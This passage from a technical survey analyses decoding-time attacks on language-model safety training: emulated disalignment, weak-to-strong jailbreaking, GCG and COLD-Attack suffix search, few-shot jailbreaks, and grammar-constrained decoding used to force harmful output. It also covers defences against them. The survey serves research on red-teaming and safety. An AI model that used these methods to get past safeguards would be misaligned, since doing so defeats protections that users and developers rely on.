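approximates a model trained with penalty $\beta/\lambda$, where $h_t^{\text{align}}$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the aligned model and its reference model. At $\lambda=0$ the mixture is the reference model, at $\lambda=1$ the aligned model, and above 1 a more strongly aligned model than anyone trained. In their illustration, a request for help with payment-card fraud got instructions at 0, a warning at 1, and a sterner but partly garbled warning at 10.

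The mixture doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training one model to imitate the mixture, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts the mixture to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. All this work keeps $\lambda$ at zero or above.

### Emulated disalignment

Zhou and colleagues moved the dial below zero. Their attack, emulated disalignment, aims at the model that an adversary would get by training the base model to earn as little of the safety reward as possible. To shorten the notation, let $r$ already include the factor $1/\beta$. The adversary wants the policy $\pi$ that maximises

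$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[-\alpha\, r(x,y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

This is the ordinary alignment objective with $-\alpha r$ in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{\text{dis}}(y\mid x)&\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(-\alpha\, r(x,y)\big)\\
&=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha\log Z(x)\right)\\
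&\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{-\alpha}\\
&=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha+1}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces the unknown reward with the gap between the two models. The third drops $Z(x)$, which is the same for every reply, and the fourth collects the powers of $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The result is Liu, Guo and colleagues' mixture with $\lambda=-\alpha$. It is exact for whole replies, but models generate one token at a time, so the attack approximates it by applying the same expression to each next-token distribution.

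Suppose only two tokens can come next, one that begins a compliant answer and one that begins a refusal, and let $\alpha=1$. The base model complies with probability 0.40 and its aligned version with probability 0.05. The weight for compliance is $0.40^2/0.05=3.2$ and the weight for refusal is $0.60^2/0.95\approx0.38$, so the reversed model complies with probability about 0.89. If stronger alignment had lowered the aligned model's probability of complying to 0.01, the weights would be 16 and about 0.36, and the reversed model would comply with probability about 0.98.

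The reversal multiplies the base model's odds of complying by the same factor that alignment divides them by. That factor is about 12.7 for the weaker alignment and 66 for the stronger one. If alignment had changed nothing, the reversal would leave the base model unchanged.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and an aligned model gives many of them a low probability for reasons unrelated to safety. The attack promotes those tokens too. As Zhou and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the share of harmful replies first rose and then fell, and at high values some replies turned into repetition or rows of asterisks. On released models, the researchers mostly used values of $\alpha$ well below the 1 in this example.

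### How much harm the reversal adds

Zhou and colleagues tested four families of 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral and Alpaca), each with a version before and after safety training. They took questions from three datasets, separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones, and scored the replies with two automatic judges. Emulated disalignment had the highest harmful rate in 43 of the 48 combinations of family, dataset, question type and judge. The table shows the average rate over harmful and harmless questions. The "malicious prompt" is a system prompt that tells the model to be malicious. The attack also gives this prompt to the base model.

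| Family | Aligned model, malicious prompt | Base model, malicious prompt | Base model contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

In the fourth column, which gives the most informative comparison, the program ran the base model twice, once with the malicious prompt and once with a benign one, and amplified the difference without using an aligned model. This accounts for 6.7 of the 15.7 percentage points that the full attack adds to the base model's rate for Llama 2, two thirds of the increase for Alpaca, and about a seventh for Mistral. Reversing safety training therefore contributes to the attack, but part of the effect comes from contrasting the two prompts alone.

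Putting five harmful questions and answers in the base model's prompt is even simpler, and in the three families other than Alpaca it raised the model's harmful rate to roughly that of the attack without examples. Adding examples to the attack made it more harmful still, but an adversary who has the base model can get much of the effect by prompting it.

The harmful rate is also a poor measure of whether the replies would help anyone do harm, because judges count a hateful rant as harmful just as they would count working instructions for a crime. Two of the published replies, to questions about Thanksgiving turkeys and abandoned buildings, are such rants and offer no practical help. (The dataset labels the question about buildings as harmful.) Zhou and colleagues explain that the base model, under its malicious prompt, often opens with something hostile even when the question is innocent,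 and the later tokens continue in that tone.

The aligned model does not have to be trained from the base model. Llama 1's base model produced harmful replies in 33.5% of cases when contrasted with Llama 2's chat model, and in 32.0% when contrasted with its own aligned version. Zhou and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters and found the same rise and fall with $\alpha$.

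### Safer models, more harmful reversals

These four families differ in too many ways to show whether stronger alignment makes the reversal worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on Llama 2. They trained seven aligned models from one base model on the same human preferences, varying only the KL penalty, with $1/\beta$ ranging from 1/8 (weak alignment) to 8 (strong). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained another set of models directly on the reversed preferences. They then used a reward model to score the safety of every model's replies to harmful questions.

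Over most of the range, safer aligned models had more harmful reversed versions, as the alignment paradox predicts. Unexpectedly, reversal at $\alpha=1$ produced more harmful replies than direct training towards harm, although in theory it only approximates such training.

The pattern broke down for the most strongly aligned models. Direct training was far more effective than the reversal, and raising $\alpha$ above 1 widened the gap. The reversed models gave short replies with little room for harm. This failure does not occur in the two-token example, where stronger alignment always brings the reversed model closer to certain compliance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the per-token approximation causes it, because sustained harmful answers require planning across a whole reply. A smaller $\alpha$, such as 1/4, worked better on the most strongly aligned models.

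The test therefore supports a limited version of the claim that safer models are more dangerous once reversed. It covers one dataset and one training method, and its safer models were trained with a weaker KL penalty, which also moves a model further from its base. A developer who made a model safer in another way, such as with better data, might see a different relationship.

### Small models that guide large ones

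As tested, emulated disalignment needs a base model of the same size as its target. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used small models to guide a large one, for a benign purpose. It combined the same three Llama 2 models in the same way as Mitchell and colleagues. On hateful openings from ToxiGen, this reduced toxic continuations from 67.4% to 0%. Averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, it closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and the official large chat model. The remaining gap was widest in mathematics, where accuracy on school word problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat model. On a test of common misconceptions, however, the guided model gave truthful and informative answers more often than the chat model (85.1% compared with 79.6%).

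In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same arithmetic to a large aligned model, with a small unsafe model as the expert and its safe counterpart as the anti-expert. Together, the two small models have a fifth as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter target, so they add about 20% to the computation.

The attack relies on a weakness in how models refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that the predictions of safe and unsafe models differ most for the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful question. Once an answer has begun, these predictions converge, so the small models have less influence and the large model continues from its own knowledge.

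The main result is a success rate above 99% on two sets of harmful requests. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on one set, AdvBench, show where that rate comes from. GPT-4 assigned the harm scores, and a higher score means a more harmful answer.

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Large aligned model alone | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Large aligned model, best sampling temperature | 80.3% | 1.75 |
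| Large model guided by a plain base model | 35.7% | 3.36 |
| Small unsafe model alone | 96.5% | 3.47 |
| Large model guided by the small unsafe model | 99.2% | 4.07 |

The unsafe guide behind the headline result was a small chat model that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful answers, and it already complied with 96.5% of requests on its own. When they used an ordinary released base model as the guide, which requires no training, the success rate fell to 35.7%. Most of the headline rate thus depends on someone first removing a small model's safety training. The large model makes the answers more harmful, raising the score from 3.47 to 4.07. In the row for the best sampling temperature, many of the answers counted as successes evidently contained little harm, which is another reason to read the success rates with caution.

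Tests with checkable answers give better evidence that the large model keeps its abilities under attack. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics problems. On a set of medium-difficulty competition problems, the small guide solved 37% alone and the large model without refusal training solved 52%. The attacked model solved 55%, which clearly required more than the guide's knowledge.

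Lu and colleagues also explain why the arithmetic works. They treat the aligned model as a skilled forecaster with a systematic bias, and use the small pair to measure that bias. Under idealised assumptions, multiplying the aligned model's probabilities by the ratio of the small models' probabilities is the best correction in the worst case, when error is measured by cross-entropy (the usual training loss for language models). This result applies to both DExperts and weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

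The standard method did much worse on a newer model with stronger safety training. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, weak-to-strong jailbreaking and two simpler variants each succeeded less than 30% of the time. Lu and colleagues traced the instability of the ratio to tokens with very small probabilities, where slight errors in the small models greatly change the ratio. A revised rule for combining the probabilities, which limits this amplification, succeeded as often as the small unsafe guide did on its own.

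### What an attacker needs

These attacks need token probabilities, but they are not strictly limited to open-weight models. Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using only its top five log-probabilities at each step, and improved its answers to questions about recent events. Zhou and colleagues left open whether so little information is enough to undo safety training. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) predicts that attacks of this kind will weaken when an interface hides the probabilities.

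The need for a shared vocabulary is also becoming less of an obstacle. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, convert a model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit that all text shares. Their program finds every valid token sequence that could cover the text so far and adds up the probabilities of those that continue with the same byte. A program can then combine the predictions of two models with different vocabularies. They used this to transfer ordinary post-training from one model to another, but the conversion works the same way whatever the training taught.

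Emulated disalignment also needs a version of the model from before safety training. If the developer has released one, the attacker already has a model that answers many harmful requests. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, a base Qwen model assigned a high probability to a harmful reply, while the aligned version assigned it a much lower one. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) notes that pretrained models already contain substantial harmful knowledge. A fair evaluation would therefore measure how much the attack adds to what a well-prompted base model already provides.

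### Using the contrast as a safeguard

Defenders can instead push the output away from the base model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) penalises any token that has a higher logit in the base model than in the aligned model, in proportion to the difference. For those tokens, this is equivalent to setting Liu, Guo and colleagues' dial above 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty kept the model's predictions far from the base model's throughout a reply, whereas normally they differ mainly at the start. This is only indirect evidence of safety, because penalising those tokens almost inevitably increases the distance from the base model.

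Another option is to make a model safer by using an unsafe model as the anti-expert. In *CARE* (2025), a guard model checks the output, and when it detects harm, the program deletes the latest tokens and generates replacements. To generate them, it contrasts the aligned model with an "uncensored" version of the same model, whose safety training has been removed. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) instead uses a small, carefully safety-trained model to guide a large one, much as proxy-tuning does, and it also requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

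The SafeDecoding defence combines a model's logits with those of a safety-trained expert for the first few tokens of each reply. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) tested it on requests for adult content and found that it preserved helpfulness but improved safety only slightly.

Whoever runs the model can also leave such a safeguard out, so it can protect a company's chat service but not downloaded weights, the main target of these attacks. A defence for open-weight models has to change the weights themselves. Zhao and colleagues tried this by briefly training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to make a set of harmful answers less likely. The model lost almost no general ability, and attacks that vary the sampling settings became 20 to 40% less successful, but the success rate of weak-to-strong jailbreaking fell by only 5 to 10%.

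## Searching for text that meets several requirements at once

The methods in the last two sections choose one token at a time, so a requirement that concerns the whole text, such as leading naturally into a given ending, has little influence on the early words. Other methods start from a complete draft and revise every position together until the text meets a list of requirements. Researchers first used this approach for tasks such as completing stories. Others then turned it into a search for jailbreak prompts by adding one requirement, and a third group used the same kind of search to find safer answers.

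### Requirements as an energy function

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, give each requirement a function $f_i(y)$ that is higher the better the text $y$ meets it. The energy is the weighted sum of these functions with its sign reversed, and low-energy texts are the likely ones:

$$E(y)=-\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(y),\qquad p(y)=\frac{\exp(-E(y))}{Z}.$$

This has the same form as Section 1's formula, except that fluency, as measured by the original language model, is now one of several requirements. Suppose one draft has a log-probability of $-20$ but lacks a required keyword, and another has a log-probability of $-23$ and includes it. If fluency has weight 1 and including the keyword lowers the energy by 5, the energies are 20 and 18, so the second draft is $e^2\approx7$ times as likely as the first.

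There are far too many possible texts to score them all, so COLD follows the gradient of the energy. Words have no gradient, and COLD therefore works on a "soft" draft $\tilde y$, which holds a full vector of logits at every position. The language model reads each soft position as a weighted average of word embeddings, as in PPLM. Starting from the model's own most likely continuation, the program repeats the update

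$$\tilde y\leftarrow\tilde y-\eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y)+\epsilon.$$

The gradient step, of size $\eta$, lowers the energy, while the random noise $\epsilon$ keeps the draft from settling too early. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, produces samples from $p$ instead of a single best text if the noise and steps shrink suitably. Qin and colleagues typically ran 2,000 updates and reduced the noise a hundredfold over the run.

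The program then turns the soft draft back into words, working from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft draft. Picking the highest logit from the whole vocabulary tends to give clumsy text because the requirements conflict.

Qin and colleagues tested COLD with GPT-2 XL on three tasks. One was to write a sentence connecting a given opening to a given ending. Human raters scored COLD's overall coherence at 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient method and 2.70 for a model that saw only the opening. In another task, COLD included 94.5% of the required keywords, compared with 91.0% for a specialised method, but its fluency rating was lower (2.07 against 2.53 out of 3). The third task was to rewrite a story's ending to fit a changed beginning while keeping as much of the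 original as possible.

These gains are modest, and they came with slow generation and a loss of quality. One sample took about 34 seconds. When the researchers removed any one of three requirements from the connecting-sentence task, grammar ratings rose and coherence ratings fell. The same competition between requirements later weakened the attack built on COLD.

### From universal triggers to GCG

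That attack takes its extra requirement from a separate line of work, which searches for prompts instead of replies. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string of tokens that would cause a chosen error when added to any input. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss for the attacker's target, replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

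$$(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e\mathcal L.$$

One gradient therefore gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The program makes the most promising replacement, computes a new gradient, and continues until the string stops improving.

The search worked well on the models of the time. Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word reduced accuracy on the sentences that did follow from about 90% to below 1%. The word had the same effect on a third model that was not used in the search. Wallace and colleagues also used the triggers to confirm that models had learned shortcuts from biases in their training data.

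A year later, two of the same researchers worked with others on *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which used a variant of the search to find tokens that help a model give correct answers. It tested what BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks, had already learned, without training them further. On film reviews, the optimised prompt brought RoBERTa to 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. On a test of factual knowledge, the optimised prompts retrieved the right answer 43.3% of the time, against 34.1% for the best single prompts from earlier work. The best optimised prompts were mostly strings of unrelated words.

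Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned AutoPrompt back into an attack, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It appends a string, the suffix, to a harmful request and adjusts it to minimise

$$\mathcal L(x)=-\log p(z\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the request with its suffix and $z$ is an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The loss covers only this opening because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. At each step, the program uses the gradient to list promising replacements for every position in the suffix, tests a random selection of them exactly, and keeps the best.

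AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and considers replacements only there, while GCG considers them at every position. This seemingly small change raised the success rate, measured by exact matches with the target opening, from 25% to 88% on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model.

A single suffix can work across many requests and models if it is optimised to reduce their combined loss. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open-weight models and tested them on commercial ones. The suffixes succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but in only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Vicuna, one of the open-weight models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models.

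### One added requirement

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text can catch them. In *COLD-Attack*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) wanted attacks that also read naturally. They describe the task as finding a text $y$ that meets a list of conditions, the first being that $y$ succeeds as an attack and the second that it is fluent. They observe that without the first condition this is controllable text generation, so algorithms for that problem can also produce attacks if given a term for attack success. They used one of these algorithms, COLD, and added GCG's loss to its energy.

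COLD-Attack has three settings, each of which closely resembles ordinary writing. In the continuation setting, the search adds text after the request, and the two together must read fluently. In the paraphrase setting, it rewrites the whole request while keeping its meaning, which leaves no separate suffix for a defender to remove. The energy is then

$$E(y)=\lambda_1E_{\text{attack}}(y)+\lambda_2E_{\text{fluency}}(y)+\lambda_3E_{\text{similarity}}(y,x),$$

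where $x$ is the original request. This is much like rewriting a story's ending. In the position setting, the search places text between the request and a fixed instruction about the style or format of the answer. It has to fit both sides, like the sentence that connects an opening to an ending.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on four open-weight 7-billion-parameter models, using 50 harmful requests. The table gives success rates in the continuation setting, as judged by GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues' version of AutoDAN also searches for fluent suffixes, one token at a time.

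| Method | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 | Perplexity (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 30% | 26% | 4% | 4% | – |
| Universal triggers | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 8,962 |
| GCG | 92% | 84% | 42% | 68% | 5,740 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 70% | 68% | 32% | 28% | 1,142 |
| AutoDAN | 84% | 80% | 84% | 68% | 152 |
| COLD-Attack | 86% | 84% | 90% | 66% | 25 |

COLD-Attack's clear advantage is fluency. It was also about ten times faster than GCG, taking roughly 20 minutes per request on one graphics processor, while GCG took more than three hours. Their success rates are harder to compare, because Guo and colleagues generated eight candidates per request with COLD-Attack and had GPT-4 select the most harmful result, but used only one candidate for GCG. AutoDAN also had eight. By Section 1's formula for repeated tries, a success rate of about 13% per try would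 give 66% over eight tries.

In the paraphrase setting, the added requirement made attacks succeed much more often. When GPT-4 simply reworded the requests, 4 to 24% succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 74 to 90% of COLD-Attack's paraphrases. The search could also give the paraphrase a positive or negative tone. Negative wording worked better on Mistral (90% against 60%), while positive wording worked better on Llama 2 (58% against 40%).

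In the position setting, COLD-Attack succeeded on Llama 2 for 80 to 88% of requests across four kinds of instruction, while AutoDAN reached 66 to 74% and GCG 42 to 52%. The harmful answers also followed the style or format instruction in 64 to 72% of cases, so the attacker kept some control over their form.

Prompts from the continuation setting transferred only partly to closed models. They succeeded in 16 to 32% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 30 to 36% on GPT-4, depending on which open-weight model was used in the search. Unmodified requests succeeded in 2% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 6% on GPT-4. In the same test, GCG succeeded in 10 to 16% of cases on GPT-3.5, far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported as their best result. They had found their suffixes by searching over many requests and several models at once.

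The main experiments left out the models' system prompts. Users of the code pointed this out after publication, and Guo and colleagues repeated the test with system prompts. The success rate fell from 66% to 38% on Llama 2 and from 90% to 64% on Mistral, but did not fall on Vicuna. Guo and colleagues suspect that the other requirements, such as fluency, keep the search from lowering the attack term far enough. GCG, which has no other requirement to meet, brought the same term close to zero even with a system prompt.

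### Older attacks and newer models

The chat models in these experiments date from 2023, so the success rates are poor evidence about models from 2025 and 2026. Both attacks need gradients, which an attacker cannot get from a closed model. An attack on a closed model therefore depends on a prompt found on another model transferring to it, and GCG's prompts transferred very unevenly even in 2023.

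A provider can also screen the model's answers. When Guo and colleagues passed the open-weight models' answers through Llama Guard, a safety classifier, COLD-Attack's success rate, measured by keyword matching, fell from 92–100% to 32–42%. Attacks that target only the first few words of the reply may also work less well on the many newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

Open-weight models are more exposed, because anyone can compute their gradients and repeat the search on each new release. The failure of an old attack does not prove that a new model is robust, as Lu and colleagues showed when they revised weak-to-strong jailbreaking. A fair test of GCG or COLD-Attack on a current model would let the attacker adapt the objective and the search to that model.

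### The same search for safer answers

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, applied Langevin dynamics to the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. Their method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), uses the energy

$$E(x,y)=-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\alpha\,r(x,y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before alignment and $r$ is a reward model's score. The distribution proportional to $\exp(-E)$ is the best aligned policy from Section 1, with $\alpha$ as the strength of control. The program samples an answer, treats its logits as a soft draft, and feeds that draft to both the language model and the reward model. After up to 50 updates, it converts the result into words.

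The usual way to apply a reward model without training is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 520 harmful requests, using a classifier to count harmful answers. The first three models had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training.

| Model | No steering | Best of 64 | Best rival method | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
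| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.0% | 43.9% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.4% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, aligned | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The improvement was largest for the weakest models, as one would expect if sampling rarely produces a safe answer. The aligned model had almost no room to improve. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SEA took 9.2 seconds per answer, compared with 7.3 for best-of-64 sampling.

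Only part of the improvement comes from the reward, since the smallest model's harmful rate still fell from 66.0% to 19.6% when the researchers removed the reward term. They attribute this to the random movement of the search, which explores more answers. The search may also have made some answers incoherent, which a classifier that looks only for harm would count as safe. Results on other tasks make this less likely to be the full explanation. With the aligned model, SEA raised the share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions from 72% to 89%, and nearly all answers were still informative. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, whereas best-of-64 sampling reduced it to 16.0%.

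Because SEA revises all positions together, it can also steer the later part of an answer towards a refusal when an attacker forces the answer to begin with a few compliant words. On 50 harmful requests with forced openings of three lengths, the aligned model with SEA never gave a harmful answer. This is a good result for a small test, but a true failure rate as high as 6% could still plausibly produce zero failures in 50.

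### Prompts optimised to keep a model refusing

Defenders have also adapted GCG itself. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, search for a suffix that the company running the model adds to every prompt. The target is now a refusal, $y'$, in place of the compliant opening. An attacker can respond to the defence, so they put the attacker inside the objective:

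$$\min_{s}\;-\log p\big(y'\mid \tilde x^{*},s\big),\qquad \tilde x^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde x\in\mathcal A(x)}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde x,s).$$

Here $s$ is the defensive suffix, $\mathcal A(x)$ is the set of jailbroken versions of the request $x$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss. The program first tries several known jailbreaks against the current suffix and selects the one with the lowest attacker's loss. It then uses GCG's procedure to replace tokens in the suffix so that a refusal becomes more likely, and after a fixed number of rounds it returns to the first step. This method follows the pattern of adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on the most damaging inputs found so far, but the method changes only the prompt.

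On the JailbreakBench benchmark, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2. Zhou, Li and Wang report that the suffix adds negligible overhead and has only a minor effect on responses to harmless prompts. The suffix also transfers to models whose weights the defender cannot see, as GCG's suffixes do.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than these results. One is that the suffix cannot raise the success rate of a known attack on the requests used to optimise it. Another limits how much of the benefit disappears on new requests from the same source. For 100 requests, the chance of losing 10 percentage points or more is at most about 14%. Such a bound normally applies to a suffix fixed in advance, but here the search fits the suffix to those requests, so the real loss could be larger. The defence also depends on which jailbreaks the program tries. Prompt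 Adversarial Tuning, a defence that Yichuan Mo and colleagues developed at about the same time, has a similar objective but optimises only against GCG. Zhou, Li and Wang think this may limit its use against other attacks.

### Attack and defence by example

Prompts can shift a model towards compliance or refusal without any gradient search. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this ability for both an attack and a defence in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Both methods put examples of harmful questions and answers before the user's request. The examples show a model complying in the attack and refusing in the defence.

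Wei and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. They treat the language model as a mixture of a harmful writer, with weight $w$, and a safe writer, with weight $1-w$. Each example is evidence about which of them is writing, and it multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ measures how different the two writers' answers are. To bring the expected harmfulness of the reply within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful writer's, it is enough to have

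$$k\ge\frac1\Delta\left(\ln2+\ln\frac1w+\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

harmful examples. The condition for safe examples is the same with $1-w$ in place of $w$. For a mostly safe model with $w=0.01$, $\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, nine harmful examples are enough for the attack and four refusals for the defence. The model assumes that earlier examples change only the odds between the writers and never what either would write, which is a considerable simplification.

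The experiments fit the prediction that an attacker needs more examples than a defender. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, attacks with five harmful examples succeeded on 1% of requests, those with ten on 46% and those with twenty on 81%. Two example refusals in the prompt reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes transferred from other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2. The refusals helped much less when the attacker ran GCG with them already in the prompt, reducing the average success rate across three open-weight models only from 65% to 40%. The defence hardly changed scores on two general benchmarks, but neither focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, so they give little information about false refusals.

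Wei and colleagues also tested the two methods against each other on Vicuna. With two refusals placed before the harmful examples, the success rate of a single harmful example fell from 8% to 1%, but ten harmful examples still succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 87% without the defence. An attacker can add examples until the model's context window is full, which happened at 10 to 15 examples for the small models in these tests. Wei and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead place the refusals after the user's text.

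## Grammars, output formats and forced openings

Qin and colleagues' search makes unwanted text unlikely but not impossible. Constrained decoding is stricter because it forbids every token that would break a given grammar or format. This protects software that would fail on a single missing bracket, but it can also block refusals, because they often break the format too.

### How a format becomes a mask

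A developer usually describes the format with a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid text, or with a JSON schema. JSON is a common way of writing data as named fields, and a schema lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. Outlines, an open-source tool, compiles the schema into a finite state machine, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains. The machine tracks how much of the format is complete and what may come next. If a field may hold only "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and the output so far is "ne", the machine permits only tokens that lead to "negative" or "neutral". Enforcing a grammar with unlimited nesting, such as that of a programming language, also requires a record of which brackets are still open.

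*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the generation loop. At step $t$, a component called the completion engine checks every token in the vocabulary and returns a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for tokens that satisfy the constraints and 0 for all others. The program then draws the next token from

$$p_G(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{m_t(x_t)\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v}m_t(v)\,p(v\mid x_{<t})}.$$

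Suppose a model would begin a refusal with probability 0.95 and two permitted answers with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01. If the format doesn't allow a refusal, the mask sets the refusal's probability to zero. Dividing by the remaining 0.05 raises the two answers to 0.80 and 0.20, so the model now answers every time. No finite $\lambda$ in Section 1's formula could do this, because the refusal would always keep some probability. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) observes that the grammar changes only the set of possible outputs, not the prompt or the weights.

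Masking one token at a time also differs from sampling valid texts in proportion to their original probabilities. *ATLAS-RTC* (2026) cites earlier work which found that simple masking can distort the model's distribution. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but only 1% of A's continuations are valid, by probability, while all of B's are. Among valid texts, A should then account for about 8%. But because A can still lead to a valid text, the mask leaves it at 90% and later forces the output into the 1% of continuations that are valid.

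### Valid output and correct output

Companies use constrained decoding to extract data from documents and to let models call other software with arguments in the right form. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, from 2024, reports that a new model with constrained decoding followed complex schemas perfectly in the company's tests, while an older model scored below 40%. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so constrained decoding does not account for the whole difference.

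*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a grammar rules out malformed JSON and invalid database queries, and that richer constraints can block some errors in how code uses types and variables. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, most research on the safety of constrained decoding has used it to enforce safety rules.

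But a valid query can still be the wrong one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which measured this trade-off in small models, found that constraints help when they remove syntax errors without disrupting the model's work on the task, and hurt when they turn a visible format failure into a valid but wrong answer. A grammar can make refusals disappear in the same way, because the receiving software gets a well-formed answer instead of a refusal that it cannot read.

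### Attacks through the grammar

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned this weakness into a jailbreak in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. They distinguish the data plane, the ordinary exchange of prompt and response, from the control plane, the grammar or schema sent with a request. Safety checks mostly examine the data plane, but the customer writes the control plane, which also shapes the answer.

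In their attack, the grammar first forces certain text into the output, and the model then continues from it in a part of the format that allows free writing. The forced text becomes part of the context for everything the model predicts next, so an innocuous prompt can lead to a harmful answer. The simpler version hides the request in the grammar. The other version splits the request between prompt and grammar so that neither looks harmful alone, and the model combines the parts as it writes.

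Zhang and colleagues tested 13 open-weight and proprietary models on five sets of harmful requests. The divided version succeeded in 94.3 to 99.5% of cases on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. By contrast, 520 plain harmful requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced six harmful answers, or about 1.1%. Basic checks of the grammar mitigated the simpler version, but the divided version still succeeded in 75.8% of cases against a guard that examined both planes together. When the attack worked, the answers from more capable models were more harmful.

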